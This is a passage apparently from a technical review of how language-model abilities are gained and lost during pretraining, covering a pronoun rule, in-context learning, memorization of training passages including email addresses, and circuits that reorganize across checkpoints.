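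By Pythia's standard, the small model never reached late training. The collapse began at about step 2,800, after some 184 million tokens, which Pythia processes in 88 steps.

The effect also appears in public checkpoints. Li and Sreedhar ran the pronoun test on five Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, and on the 1-billion-weight OLMo. Every model acquired the rule early. The smaller Pythia models then lost it, with the largest drop in the smallest model, while their accuracy on agreement items stayed at or near its ceiling. There was no collapse in models with 410 million weights or more.

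### How a gradual change becomes an abrupt flip

In the web run where accuracy fell from 0.94 to zero, the margin changed more mildly. The margin here is the log-probability of "she" minus that of "he", which Li and Sreedhar averaged over their prompts with girls' names. It peaked at +1.46 nats and finished at −0.75, so the model went from favoring "she" by about four to one to favoring "he" by about two to one. Accuracy fell all the way to zero because it registers only which word is more likely.

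How sharply accuracy falls depends on how similar the items are. Suppose the margins on a set of items follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Accuracy is the share of items with a positive margin:

accuracy = Φ(μ/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ at 0.5 nats:

| Mean margin (nats) | Probability of the rule's answer, out of the two | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
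| +1.0 | 73% | 98% |
| +0.5 | 62% | 84% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| −0.5 | 38% | 16% |
| −1.0 | 27% | 2% |

Items built from one template and preceded by the same worked examples tend to have similar margins, so a shift in the margins moves them across zero at nearly the same time. A varied benchmark has margins spread over many nats, so the same shift moves only the few items near zero across it, and the score barely changes.

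OLMo 3's collapse on the easy sums requires a larger shift in the mean margin than this table covers. The mean margin is about 0.9 standard deviations above zero when accuracy is 81%, and at least 3 below zero when none of the 494 items is right. If σ were 0.5 nats, the mean would have to fall by about 2 nats in 20 billion tokens and then rise by the same amount in the next 20 billion. That is a much smaller change than forgetting how to subtract, but it is too large for the scoring rule to explain.

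Wen and colleagues tested the effect of the scoring rule by plotting the probability of the right answer minus that of the habit's answer, and the swings remained. That score also flattens out at both ends. If there are only two possible answers, a steady change in the margin (the difference in log-probability) from +2 to −2 nats takes the difference in probability from +0.76 to −0.76, with most of the drop in the middle. A plot of the margin itself would show whether the model's preference changed gradually or suddenly.

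Li and Sreedhar treat the timing of the crossing as evidence about the mechanism. In the two web runs with a usable margin (one that reached 0.5 nats at some point), the average margin crossed zero at steps 2,800 and 2,900, and accuracy began to collapse at steps 2,800 and 3,000. This agreement is nearly guaranteed when the items are alike, because accuracy counts the positive margins. The size of the margin is more informative. It stayed small throughout the web runs, whereas in the full-length TinyStories runs it averaged +3.68 at the end of training.

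### Editing the training text

If support frequency determines which rules survive, changing it should change the outcome. Li and Sreedhar edited the TinyStories text, replacing "she" with "he" after girls' names at three rates and changing nothing else. With 43.7% of the pronouns changed, the evidence for and against the rule was about even, and the average margin fell from +3.68 to +0.27. None of the three runs lost the rule outright, but only one kept it by the 0.8 criterion. At 64.5%, all three runs lost the rule, but two also failed unrelated grammar tests, so Li and Sreedhar discarded the result under a condition they had set beforehand. With every pronoun changed, the margin fell to −2.99 and all three runs lost the rule.

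They repeated the experiment on the choice between "a" and "an", this time changing "an" to "a" before words that begin with a vowel.

| Share of "an" changed | Examples for the rule per example against | Final accuracy, mean of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.4 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 66.7% | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 75% | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.00 |

Accuracy fell with each increase in the dose of edited examples, while unrelated abilities stayed within 0.05 of their usual level. Each edit turns an example for the rule into an example against it, so the table shows the effect of contradicting the rule, not just of removing evidence for it. Li and Sreedhar cite earlier work in which models learned a construction even after researchers had filtered out all direct examples of it.

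Restoring the pronoun rule was much harder. Li and Sreedhar added sentences about girls and "she", and matching ones about boys and "he", to the web text, at up to three times the density at which the rule survives in TinyStories. No run recovered the rule. At the density that matched TinyStories, the average margin ended slightly positive, at +0.16, but accuracy did not recover. They then tried adding all the extra sentences before the point of collapse. One of the three runs got every conflict item right while the extra sentences lasted but lost the rule when they stopped.

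They conclude that a rule is easy to destroy and hard to restore, but the two edits weren't equivalent. The destructive edit changed natural sentences about the names in the test. The restorative edit added artificial sentences about other names, so that the model couldn't pass by memorizing them. To recover the rule, the model therefore had to generalize from a small set of invented sentences to names that weren't in them. A model with 11.5 million weights might fail to do that even if more natural evidence would have restored the rule.

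Li and Sreedhar wrote down 42 predictions before reading the relevant data. Of these, 22 came true, 12 failed, and 8 could not be scored because a measurement or an edit failed its own checks. The failures include both of their theory's predictions about the threshold between keeping and losing a rule. Accuracy should have risen with the ratio of supporting to opposing examples, but among the models trained on web text, the correlation was +0.80 for the full corpus and −0.50 for each of the two smaller amounts of data. Part of the problem was that the counting program missed most girls' names in the web text because the tokenizer had split them into pieces. They later tried a simpler count of adjacent words, which found 4,547 examples for the pronoun rule and 9,908 against it. The editing experiments support the claim that contradictory evidence makes a model lose a rule, but the claim that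 the frequency of such evidence in ordinary text predicts whether the rule survives still needs a test with a working counter.

### Displaced or erased

A model that stops following a rule may have lost its knowledge of the rule (erasure), or it may still have that knowledge while a competing habit overrides it (displacement). A test score at a single checkpoint can't distinguish the two, but the model's later behavior sometimes can.

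Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) gave a clear example of displacement in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. They trained a transformer on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, then fine-tuned it on new biographies whose answers resembled only those in set B. Recall of set A collapsed, partly recovered as fine-tuning continued, and then slowly declined. No fact from set A appeared during fine-tuning, so the recovery could only have come from knowledge that had survived the collapse.

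They explain it with a small associative memory. Each fact has a key, a vector that stands for its subject:

k = √α μ + √(1 − α) e

Here μ is a component that all keys share, e is particular to the fact, and α sets how much of the structure is common. When the model trains on new facts, the internal states of all the old facts move in the same direction, at a speed of α times the average error on the new facts. This shift favors the kind of answer the new facts have, so answers of that kind outscore the old ones, although the old facts keep nearly the same positions relative to one another. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift interferes with them, because a normalization layer holds the total size of each state constant, and training then reverses it. Meanwhile, small changes particular to each fact accumulate and cause the slow, lasting decline.

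When Palit and colleagues subtracted the common shift in the transformer, the collapse disappeared. In a pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update restored its recall of the old facts. Fine-tuning on new facts changes the training data, while the data mix in late pretraining stays steady, so the same mechanism may not be at work in OLMo 3. But the experiments give a usable sign that an ability was displaced, which is that it returns without practice.

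OLMo 3's accuracy on easy arithmetic problems recovered within 20 billion tokens, and its scores on math word problems stayed stable throughout. The model could evidently still subtract, but a habit of counting up had overridden that ability on the easy problems.

The pronoun rule is a harder case. Li and Sreedhar call it displacement because the small models still passed the agreement items. But a model that always prefers "he" passes them too, so this shows only that the models could still form the sentence. They also used a simple classifier to read the gender of the name from the model's internal state at the point of prediction. It was right 56% of the time at the end of training, close to chance, but only 50% to 64% of the time while the rule was working, so the low final figure doesn't show that anything was lost. They also copied components between the model's best and final checkpoints.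 Copying one late component from the final checkpoint into the best one removed at least half of the best checkpoint's margin, while no single component copied the other way recovered more than 38% of that margin. This result and the failed rescue suggest real damage, but neither is conclusive.

### In-context learning that fades

Older experiments found that in-context learning can fade even though it solves the training task perfectly. In in-context learning, a model uses examples in its prompt to do a task, with no change to its weights. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained small transformers to label images of handwritten characters. Each prompt contained eight labeled images, followed by a ninth for the model to label. Three of the eight came from the same class as the ninth, so the model could copy the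 label from the prompt. The labels never changed during training, so it could also memorize them.

To see whether the model was using the labels in the prompt or recalling them from training, Singh and colleagues tested it on prompts whose labels they had replaced with 0 and 1 at random, so that only the prompt could supply the answer. Accuracy on these prompts rose, peaked and then slowly declined, while the training loss kept falling. Earlier researchers had stopped training the same setup after 500,000 steps, before the peak, whereas Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for up to 50 million.

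They found that making the model deeper did not help. Wider models kept the ability longer, as did models with more classes to learn. L2 regularization, a penalty on large weights, worked best and stopped the decline for as long as they trained. It worked when applied to the feed-forward layers or the image encoder, but not when applied only to the attention layers. Since feed-forward layers are thought to store memorized facts, they took this as evidence that memorization was displacing in-context learning. L2 regularization would be worth trying on the pronoun rule, because Li and Sreedhar trained their web models without weight decay, a similar penalty.

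In a follow-up, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) corrected the account of what replaces in-context learning. They gave a two-layer model a new test in which the prompt swapped the labels of two familiar classes. A score of 1 meant that the model followed the prompt, and 0 meant that it relied on memory. During training, the score rose, then fell through 0.5 to 0. The model ended up with a hybrid strategy in which it remembered the image's correct label but could produce that label only if it appeared somewhere in the prompt.

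In-context learning and the hybrid strategy shared parts. The second-layer attention heads that copied labels during the in-context phase kept doing so in the hybrid phase, and only the first layer changed its role. A model trained on data that only in-context learning could solve learned slowly, but it learned quickly when the researchers gave it the trained second layer from a model with the hybrid strategy. So the hybrid strategy had helped in-context learning appear before eventually replacing it. In-context learning did not fade when the researchers changed the data so that the prompt contained the exact image the model had to label, rather than just another image from its class.

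The swapped-label test is nearly the same as the flipped-answer test that Wen and colleagues gave to OLMo 3. The score rises once and falls once in the small models, but it goes up and down repeatedly for trillions of tokens in OLMo 3. Singh and colleagues suggested in 2023 that natural language might postpone the decline because it has a very large vocabulary and many rare words. OLMo 3 still has the ability after 5.9 trillion tokens, so the decline is either extremely slow in large language models or doesn't happen.

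### Does scale remove the losses?

Larger models seem to keep the pronoun rule, since no Pythia model of 410 million weights or more lost it. Yet the alternation in OLMo 3 and Apertus appears in models up to 170 times as large. The two findings are compatible because the tests differ in difficulty. Li and Sreedhar tested one simple rule that larger models master easily. Wen and colleagues built prompts with dozens of worked examples that invite the wrong answer, and on the harder prompts the larger models alternate while the smaller ones follow the habit. One loss can therefore disappear with scale while others appear in larger models.

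The larger models followed the rule more often for the same number of training tokens. But a larger model uses more computation per token, and the advantage disappeared when Wen and colleagues plotted accuracy against total computation.

Larger models can also lose more of an ability during training. Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, tested eight Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, at eight points in training. On five of their 12 tasks, accuracy fell as training went on, and it fell more in the larger models. One of the five requires ending a famous quotation with a different word, such as completing "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy". Larger models and longer training strengthen memorization of the original, which makes "fonder" more likely. On another task, which requires copying a sentence exactly, including an error, only the 12-billion-weight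 model got worse during training, after having been among the best.

*Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports similar results for Anthropic models, which Michaelov and Bergen describe as ranging up to 52 billion weights. Performance on some tasks got worse during training, mainly in the larger models. In the largest model, one trend fell, rose and fell again within a single run. All these tasks came from collections of problems on which larger models were already known to do worse, so they can't show how common such losses are. Michaelov and Bergen also had only eight checkpoints for a whole run, so they could not have seen a collapse as brief as OLMo 3's.

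| Study | Models (weights) | The competing habit | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Sreedhar | Pythia, 70 million to 1.4 billion | the commoner pronoun | loss gets shallower, none from 410 million up |
| Wen and colleagues | OLMo 3 and Apertus, 7 to 70 billion | familiar labels, patterns in the prompt, plausible falsehoods | rule wins more often, alternation continues on harder tests |
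| Michaelov and Bergen | Pythia, 70 million to 12 billion | famous quotations, popular misconceptions | loss gets deeper on 5 of 12 tasks |
| Singh and colleagues | small transformers on images | memorized labels | depth doesn't help, width slows the loss |

The direction seems to depend on whether a larger model strengthens the rule or the habit more. A larger model is better at connecting "Sue" with "she", which helps the rule, and at remembering quotations, which helps the habit. This explanation loosely fits all four rows, but nobody has tested it by measuring both sides of the margin across model sizes.

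For late training, the study by Wen and colleagues is stronger evidence than the one by Li and Sreedhar because it follows large models trillions of tokens into their runs, though it has only one run per model and uses unusual prompts. Li and Sreedhar repeated their runs and edited the data more thoroughly, but the model they edited never reached late training.

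## Tracking memorized passages across checkpoints

A model can also gain or lose the ability to reproduce a passage of its training text word for word. Passages are easier to trace than rules, because a researcher can find the exact wording in a public training set and count its copies. Memorization matters to people whose private details or copyrighted work are in the training text.

### The 32-token extraction test

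Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, defined a test that later researchers adopted for Pythia. They prompt the model with the first 32 tokens of a training sequence and let it continue greedily, which means it always takes the most probable next token. Then they compare the next 32 tokens with the original:

memorization score = (positions where the generated and original tokens match) / 32

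A passage is extractable, or memorized, if its score is 1. This requires the correct token to be the model's top prediction at all 32 positions, so the result depends on the smallest of the 32 margins.

Suppose the passage is a software license that continues "You may obtain a copy of the License". At one checkpoint, the model gives the correct token 95% probability at 31 of the 32 positions. At the remaining position, it gives 52% to "the" and 46% to "this", so it reproduces the passage exactly. A thousand steps later, the only difference is that "the" has 48% and "this" has 50%. The model now writes "a copy of this License", and the passage no longer counts as memorized even if the other 31 tokens still match.

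The average loss over the 32 tokens has risen by only 0.0025 nats. If the model sampled tokens according to their probabilities, it would reproduce the passage 10.6% of the time at the first checkpoint and 9.8% at the second.

*Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) counts a passage as extractable if the probabilities of its 32 target tokens multiply to at least 0.1%, which is about 81% per token on average. The license would easily meet this threshold at both checkpoints.

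Not all memorized passages are this close to the cutoff. Biderman and colleagues found that the scores of the 12-billion-weight Pythia model have a large spike at exactly 1. They concluded that a typical memorized passage continues well past the 32 tokens they checked. When they required twice as many matching tokens, their main results hardly changed.

### Predicting memorization from early checkpoints

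Biderman and colleagues wanted to help developers whose training data contains sensitive text. If developers could tell from an early checkpoint which passages the finished model would memorize, they could stop a bad run before paying for all of it. The team tested seven Pythia checkpoints, evenly spaced through training. Running the full training text through all seven would have taken more compute than training the model, so they used only the first 64 tokens of each 2,048-token sequence.

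They compared each checkpoint with the final model on the first 23 million sequences, all of which the model had seen by the earliest checkpoint. Precision is the share of passages memorized at the checkpoint that the final model also memorized. Recall is the share of the final model's memorized passages that the checkpoint had already memorized. These are the results for the largest model:

| Share of the run completed | Precision | Recall |
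|---|---|---|
| 16% | 0.918 | 0.500 |
| 30% | 0.915 | 0.575 |
| 45% | 0.913 | 0.641 |
| 58% | 0.911 | 0.711 |
| 72% | 0.916 | 0.809 |
| 86% | 0.943 | 0.916 |

Recall matters more to the developer than precision, because a missed passage may leak from the finished model. An early checkpoint missed half of the passages that the finished model memorized. An earlier draft of the paper reported much higher recall because of an error in the analysis code. Smaller models were also poor predictors. The fully trained 70-million-weight model had memorized only 20% of the passages that the largest model memorized.

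The low recall means many passages became extractable long after the model first saw them. Biderman and colleagues did not examine the content of the passages, so their data can't show why. Some passages probably appeared again later in training. Others may have contained a few tokens that became the model's top predictions only as it got better at predicting text in general.

The table also shows that the set of memorized passages changes late in training. For every 100 passages that the final model memorized, about 8 became extractable in the last 14% of the run, while about 6 others stopped being extractable.

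### Most of the tokens come early

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) follows individual tokens at many more checkpoints. The researchers studied Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights, mainly the one with 1 billion. For each model, they chose 32 memorized passages that occur more than five times in the training text ("recited") and 32 that occur at most five times ("recollected"). They also chose two control groups of 32 passages each, with similar numbers of copies, that the final model could not reproduce.

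The loss on recited passages diverged from the loss on controls at about step 256, and the loss on recollected passages did so at about step 1,000, both within the first 1% of training. By step 10,000, the model ranked the correct token first at more than 80% of positions in the memorized passages, nearly double the rate for the controls. Strict extraction lags because a model that is correct at 80% of positions still gets about six tokens wrong in an average passage.

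The earliest part of this separation can't come from memorizing the particular passages. Eichin and colleagues used the Pythia models trained on deduplicated text, which take about 99,000 steps to go through the data once. If a passage has five copies at random places in the data, the chance that the model has seen it is only 5% by step 1,000 and 41% by step 10,000. Most recollected passages must therefore have been easy to predict before the model saw them, perhaps because the data contains near-copies that aren't included in an exact count.

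Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, found direct evidence that a model can complete a passage word for word without seeing an exact copy in training. They took 1,000 sequences that a 1-billion-weight OLMo 2 checkpoint completed word for word, removed every exact occurrence from the training text and retrained the model. The new model still completed 74% of them. Many of the sequences the original checkpoint completed were licenses and other boilerplate, which exist in many slightly different versions.

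Eichin and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict which passages the final model would memorize. With the loss alone, it was right 84% of the time at step 10,000, and adding measurements of how training affects each passage raised this to 91%. Half of the passages in this test were memorized, which makes the result look better in comparison with the recall in the older study. In the full training text, the share is only 1.6% for the largest Pythia model. If the classifier were 91% accurate on both memorized and unmemorized passages there, only about one in seven of the passages it flagged would be memorized.

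### Why repeated passages need repeating

The added measurements come from splitting each change in a passage's loss into three factors. For any one part of a weight update, such as the part due to a single training sequence:

change in loss = −(sensitivity × update size × alignment)

Sensitivity is how steeply the passage's loss changes when the weights move slightly. Update size is how far this part of the update moves the weights. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between that movement and the direction that lowers the passage's loss fastest, so it is 1 if the two directions are the same, 0 if perpendicular and −1 if opposite.

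The groups differed most in alignment. When the model trains on a copy of a recited passage, the update has an alignment of 0.3 to 0.4 with that passage, compared with about 0.25 for recollected passages and 0.18 for controls. If sensitivity and update size were equal, training on one copy would therefore lower a passage's loss about twice as much for recited passages as for controls.

Training on other text weakens the model's memorization of recited passages. The alignment between other text and these passages is negative from step 256 on and keeps falling until the end of training. Weight decay also weakens the memorization, and the damage is greatest in the lowest layers. Each new copy restores what the model has lost since the last one, which would explain why these passages need so many copies. For recollected passages, the alignment with other text stays near zero, so a few copies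 can be enough.

However, the sample includes only rare passages that the final model still reproduces. Any that other training had overwritten would not be in the recollected group, so the finding doesn't show that rare passages in general are safe from overwriting.

The measurements are also partly simulated. Pythia's checkpoints lack optimizer states, so Eichin and colleagues left out momentum and estimated the rest of the optimizer's state from fresh text. They then inserted the passages into an artificial batch at each checkpoint. The results show what a copy would do at that point in training, not what the copies in the original training run did.

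Better causal evidence that verbatim recall depends on a small part of the model came from setting about 20,000 of its 1 billion weights to zero. These weights were chosen by their influence on the memorized passages. Without them, the model no longer reproduced any of the passages, and its loss on the controls rose by less than 0.1 nats.

Eichin and colleagues took their passages from Biderman and colleagues' published list of memorized passages, but 10% to 20% of them failed the extraction test on the same models. Only a small fraction of tokens differed, so they attribute the failures to small numerical differences between hardware and software setups. They question whether strict 32-token extraction is a robust definition of memorization.

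### Passages that fade once the copies stop

If a model retains a memorized passage because it keeps seeing new copies, it should start to forget the passage when the copies stop. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Hubble* by inserting book passages, invented biographies and test questions into the training text of their own models, with up to 256 copies of each. In six runs, each training a model with 1 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, they restricted the insertions to one half or one quarter of training.

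When the passages were inserted only in the first quarter of training, the final model had not memorized them. Recall at intermediate checkpoints rose to a peak while copies were still being inserted, then decayed. When the passages were inserted only in the last quarter, the final model memorized more than a model trained with insertions throughout.

The Pythia developers had found that a sequence's place in the training order did not affect whether the model memorized it. The two results are compatible if most memorized Pythia passages have other copies elsewhere in the run, so that moving one copy has little effect on memorization.

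Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured how memorization decays after a single exposure in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the 50-billion-token mid-training stage of the 1-billion-weight OLMo 2, replacing about 0.1% of the tokens with new documents. The Allen Institute's original run used the same data apart from these replacements, so it shows what the model would have predicted without the new documents. They also paired each new document with a similar one, and a coin flip decided which of the two to insert.

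At the first checkpoint after the model saw a document, its average log-probability per token was higher than it would otherwise have been. This advantage then shrank:

| Training steps since the model saw the document | Share of the peak advantage left |
|---|---|
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 68% |
| 4,000 to 6,000 | 39% |
| 12,000 to 16,000 | 19% |

The final checkpoint alone doesn't reveal this forgetting, because documents from all stages of training ended with about the same advantage. The advantage peaked at 0.084 nats per token for documents from the first 4,000 steps, but at only 0.022 for those from after step 20,000, because the learning rate was falling to zero. The early documents then lost more of what they had gained.

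Neither experiment shows whether the lost memories are permanently lost. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) tests this with rules of an artificial grammar. After fine-tuning had suppressed some rules, networks retrained on the original data relearned most of them much faster than a new network learned them. After much longer fine-tuning, they had lost most of this advantage. The same test could show whether a model retains any trace of a lost passage.

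### Email addresses that come back

A model can start reproducing memorized text again without seeing another copy of it. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-weight model, on Wikipedia text with real email addresses inserted, each only once. After each tenth of training, they gave the model 25,000 short prompts from unrelated web text and searched its output for the addresses.

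The model repeatedly stopped producing addresses that it had produced at earlier checkpoints, and some of them reappeared later. It did not produce some other addresses at the first checkpoint after seeing them but did at a later one. Borkar and colleagues call this assisted memorization, and late in training it was more common than immediate memorization.

They suspected that overlapping text, such as another address containing the same first name, was the trigger. To test this, they went back to the checkpoint before each assisted address became extractable, removed the training text that shared a name with it, and trained again. Only 10 of the 177 addresses still became extractable. In another test, they replaced the text between an address's first occurrence in training and its extraction with fresh text from the same dataset. The address became extractable in about 36% of the trials,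 so the particular text matters, but other text can have the same effect.

This is good evidence that text about one person can lead a model to output another person's details. But the evidence comes from fine-tuning with a batch size of eight, so a single document can move the weights much more than in pretraining. The test also records only whether an address appears in the output, so a slight rise in its probability can look like a sudden recovery.

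### Later checkpoints don't learn facts faster

If a model forgets some memorized passages, it has to take in new ones to keep the same number. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) measured how well a model takes in new passages at different points in training. They resumed training from OLMo checkpoints at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, restoring the optimizer states, and inserted short passages about invented people and places.

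Each time the model saw a passage, the log-probability of the facts in it jumped and then declined. The share of the gain that remained fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps since the last exposure. Later checkpoints gained no more per exposure than earlier ones, but the 7-billion-parameter model gained more than the 1-billion-parameter model.

Chang and colleagues explain how recall can appear suddenly. Each encounter with a fact slightly raises the probability of the correct answer, and these gains add up if the next encounter comes before the last gain has faded. The model recalls the fact once the correct answer becomes its most probable continuation. If a fact appears too rarely, this never happens, however long training lasts.

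Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay During Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, trained OLMo checkpoints further on biomedical abstracts mixed with invented facts. Checkpoints from late in pretraining learned fewer of the new facts and lost more of their performance on six common benchmarks than earlier ones did. Checkpoints from about halfway through pretraining performed best overall after this further training.

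They link the decline to the feed-forward layers, which produce their output by adding up stored vectors with different weightings. As pretraining goes on, the weightings concentrate on fewer vectors, so new facts probably overwrite the same ones repeatedly. The correlation between this concentration and poor learning is above 0.9, but any two quantities that change steadily through training would correlate. A better test strengthened the least active half of the vectors in the final checkpoint, which improved both learning and retention, though not to the level of the halfway checkpoint.

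The two groups disagree about whether learning gets worse or stops improving. Chang and colleagues continued ordinary pretraining, while Kim and colleagues switched to a new kind of text, so learning probably levels off rather than getting worse during ordinary pretraining. Either way, a late checkpoint isn't especially good at learning a passage from one exposure.

### Lost passages or near ties

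Most individual disappearances look like threshold effects. Between 6% and 9% of the passages that a Pythia checkpoint had memorized were no longer extractable at the end of the run. A larger share, 10% to 20%, failed when Eichin and colleagues retested the same models with different software. Biderman and colleagues' results for different checkpoints may be more comparable with one another than with that retest, so some of the losses they found could be real. But a passage that stops being extractable because of a rounding difference must contain a near tie, like the one in the license.

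The choice of passages can also create a false rise and fall in memorization. Bordt and Pawelczyk picked their 1,000 sequences because the OLMo 2 checkpoint at step 90,000 completed them. Across the checkpoints of that run, the share of these sequences completed was highest at step 90,000. Passages that barely passed at that checkpoint will often fail at the ones before and after it, even if the model's overall tendency to memorize stays the same.

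The decay in the Hubble runs is a real change in behavior, since it affected whole groups of randomly chosen passages and was measured against models that never saw the insertions. But it was gradual, and it happened because the copies stopped. Wei and colleagues also show that whether a passage seems memorized depends on the measure. For Wikipedia passages with four copies, an 8-billion-weight model's loss clearly differed from its loss on passages it had not seen, but exact reproduction showed no difference until there were 16 copies.

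Crossing the threshold still matters if it makes a service print someone's address. The risk from an attacker who can sample many times changes more smoothly, because it depends on the probability of the whole passage. To tell real forgetting from near ties, a researcher could record the smallest margin in each passage, then retest one checkpoint on different hardware to see how much that margin varies when the model hasn't changed. If a passage's margin falls by far more than that between two checkpoints, the scoring rule can't explain the change.

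## Tracing circuits that reorganize under stable behavior

Two checkpoints can produce the same margin between two answers using different attention heads and neurons. To check for this, researchers look for the circuit, the small set of heads and neurons that causes a given behavior, at each checkpoint.

### Removing a component and swapping it

A model should predict "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". To do this, it has to detect whether the subject is singular or plural, carry that information to the end of the prompt, and make the matching verb more probable. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) uses two interventions to test whether a component takes part in this process.

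The first intervention is ablation. The researchers replace the component's output with its average output over many prompts and measure how much of the preference for "is" disappears. In the other, they run the model on "The key to the cabinet" but give the component the output it had on "The keys to the cabinet", and measure how far the preference moves toward "are". Let G be the log-probability of "is" minus that of "are", averaged over many such pairs. Then

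necessity = [G(key) − G(key, component averaged)] / G(key)

sufficiency = [G(key) − G(key, component swapped)] / [G(key) − G(keys)]

At the final checkpoint of the 1-billion-weight Pythia, G(key) is +3.48 nats and G(keys) is −3.48. Averaging the output of one head in layer 13 lowers the gap to +1.15, so the head's necessity is 67%. Swapping its output moves the gap to −1.25, so its sufficiency is 68%. After the swap, the model reads a singular subject and prefers the plural verb by about 3.5 to one. (The prompts behind these figures have the same form but are about people, such as "The guard near the doctors".)

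Either test can mislead when used alone. Ablation can damage the model more broadly. Averaging the output of the lowest feed-forward layer at the subject raised the loss on the correct verb by 0.82 nats, so Yao and colleagues left that layer out of their circuit. Swapping is more specific, because the two sentences differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. But swapping a head's output can change the answer even when the model could do without that head because other heads carry the same information.

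This model has about 131,000 feed-forward neurons, too many to test in every combination. Yao and colleagues therefore rank them by a quick estimate, each neuron's activation multiplied by the slope of the gap with respect to that activation, and run the two interventions on the top-ranked neurons.

### Heads change while the algorithm stays

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, traced circuits in the Pythia suite on four tasks. The tasks were subject-verb agreement, choosing "he" or "she" for a named person, finishing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, and naming the recipient in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". In each model with up to 2.8 billion weights, they looked for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance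 when all other connections carried activations from an altered prompt.

Models of different sizes learned each task after similar numbers of tokens and rarely got worse afterward. For the pronoun task, this seems to conflict with Li and Sreedhar, who found that the smaller Pythia models lost the rule. The scoring may explain the difference, because Tigges and colleagues averaged the preference over names of both genders. A drift toward "he" would raise the score on prompts about Paul and lower it on prompts about Mary, so the two changes could cancel out in the average.

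The heads changed during training. In the 160-million-weight model, one head began copying the recipient's name after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. The head that contributed most to counting upward, in layer 5, stopped doing so near the end of training, just as a head in layer 11 started. Performance on the tasks did not fall in either case.

Tigges and colleagues worked out how the finished model names the recipient, to find out whether the method had changed along with the heads. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use this to keep a later group of heads from attending to John, and that group copies "Mary" to the end of the prompt. Another group lowers the probability of "John". At each checkpoint, they measured how much of the effect at each step ran through heads of the expected type. The share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for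 the last step, with no large shift once the circuit had formed.

This is good evidence that new heads took over the functions of old ones, but only for one task. A switch to a new algorithm would lower these shares, but with a share of 50%, other routes could also be involved. For the larger models, the researchers tested only about a third of the checkpoints. They warn that harder tasks, which allow more kinds of solution, may behave differently. The sets of components changed less in larger models, although the pronoun circuit changed substantially even late in training.

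### Subject-verb agreement moves and thins

Yao and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement down to single neurons in the 1-billion-weight Pythia and in ten seeds of the 410-million-weight model. At step 512, the models still preferred singular verbs whatever the subject. By step 2,000, 1.4% of the way through training, the ten seeds had a median accuracy of 96.9%, and the larger model scored 99.0%. A sentence pair counted as correct only if the model chose the right verb for both sentences.

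The heads that carry the subject's grammatical number kept changing after that. The table gives the smaller of each head's necessity and sufficiency scores in the 1-billion-parameter model, whose layers are numbered 0 to 15.

| Step | Layer 15, head 7 | Layer 15, head 2 | Layer 13, head 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49% | 31% | not in the top five |
| 5,000 | 51% | 24% | 12% |
| 8,000 | 43% | 18% | 22% |
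| 18,000 | 25% | 15% | 41% |
| 50,000 | 9% | 14% | 55% |
| 143,000 | 4% | 14% | 67% |

The two heads in layer 15 carried most of the signal early on, but by the end the head in layer 13 carried most of it. The shift looks gradual across these six checkpoints, with the signal split among all three heads for thousands of steps.

Neurons at the subject that first fed the layer 15 head later fed the layer 13 head instead. To see which head a neuron fed, Yao and colleagues swapped the neuron's activation twice, once normally and once while holding a head's output from that position fixed. Any effect that disappeared the second time must have passed through the head. The new route may have an advantage because layer 15 is the last layer, so a head in layer 13 leaves two more feed-forward layers to act on the information it delivers. Yao and colleagues found neurons in both of these layers that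 raise or lower the probability of the matching verb.

The circuit also came to use fewer neurons. At step 2,000, reaching 50% on both tests required the 555 top-ranked neurons at the subject. The number fell to 83 at step 5,000 and 21 at step 18,000, then rose to 41 and ended at 31. The late rise may mean little, because the researchers tested only powers of two and interpolated between them. Of the 21 neurons at step 18,000, 18 were still in the set at the end, so the circuit shrank mostly by dropping neurons while keeping a stable core.

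Yao and colleagues also built a smaller circuit by hand for the final checkpoint, with the layer 13 head and 18 neurons, ten at the subject and eight at the end of the prompt. Its necessity is 78% and its sufficiency 83%, nearly as high as for the head plus all the feed-forward layers the circuit draws on, although those layers contain about 6,000 times as many neurons. The circuit also worked on 80 sentences from Wikipedia. Its neuron count is not comparable with the 555 at step 2,000, because the researchers chose these neurons partly by judgment and included neurons at a second position. They do not regard the circuit as the complete mechanism, since another head and some neurons at the preposition carry part of the signal.

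#### How stable the behavior was

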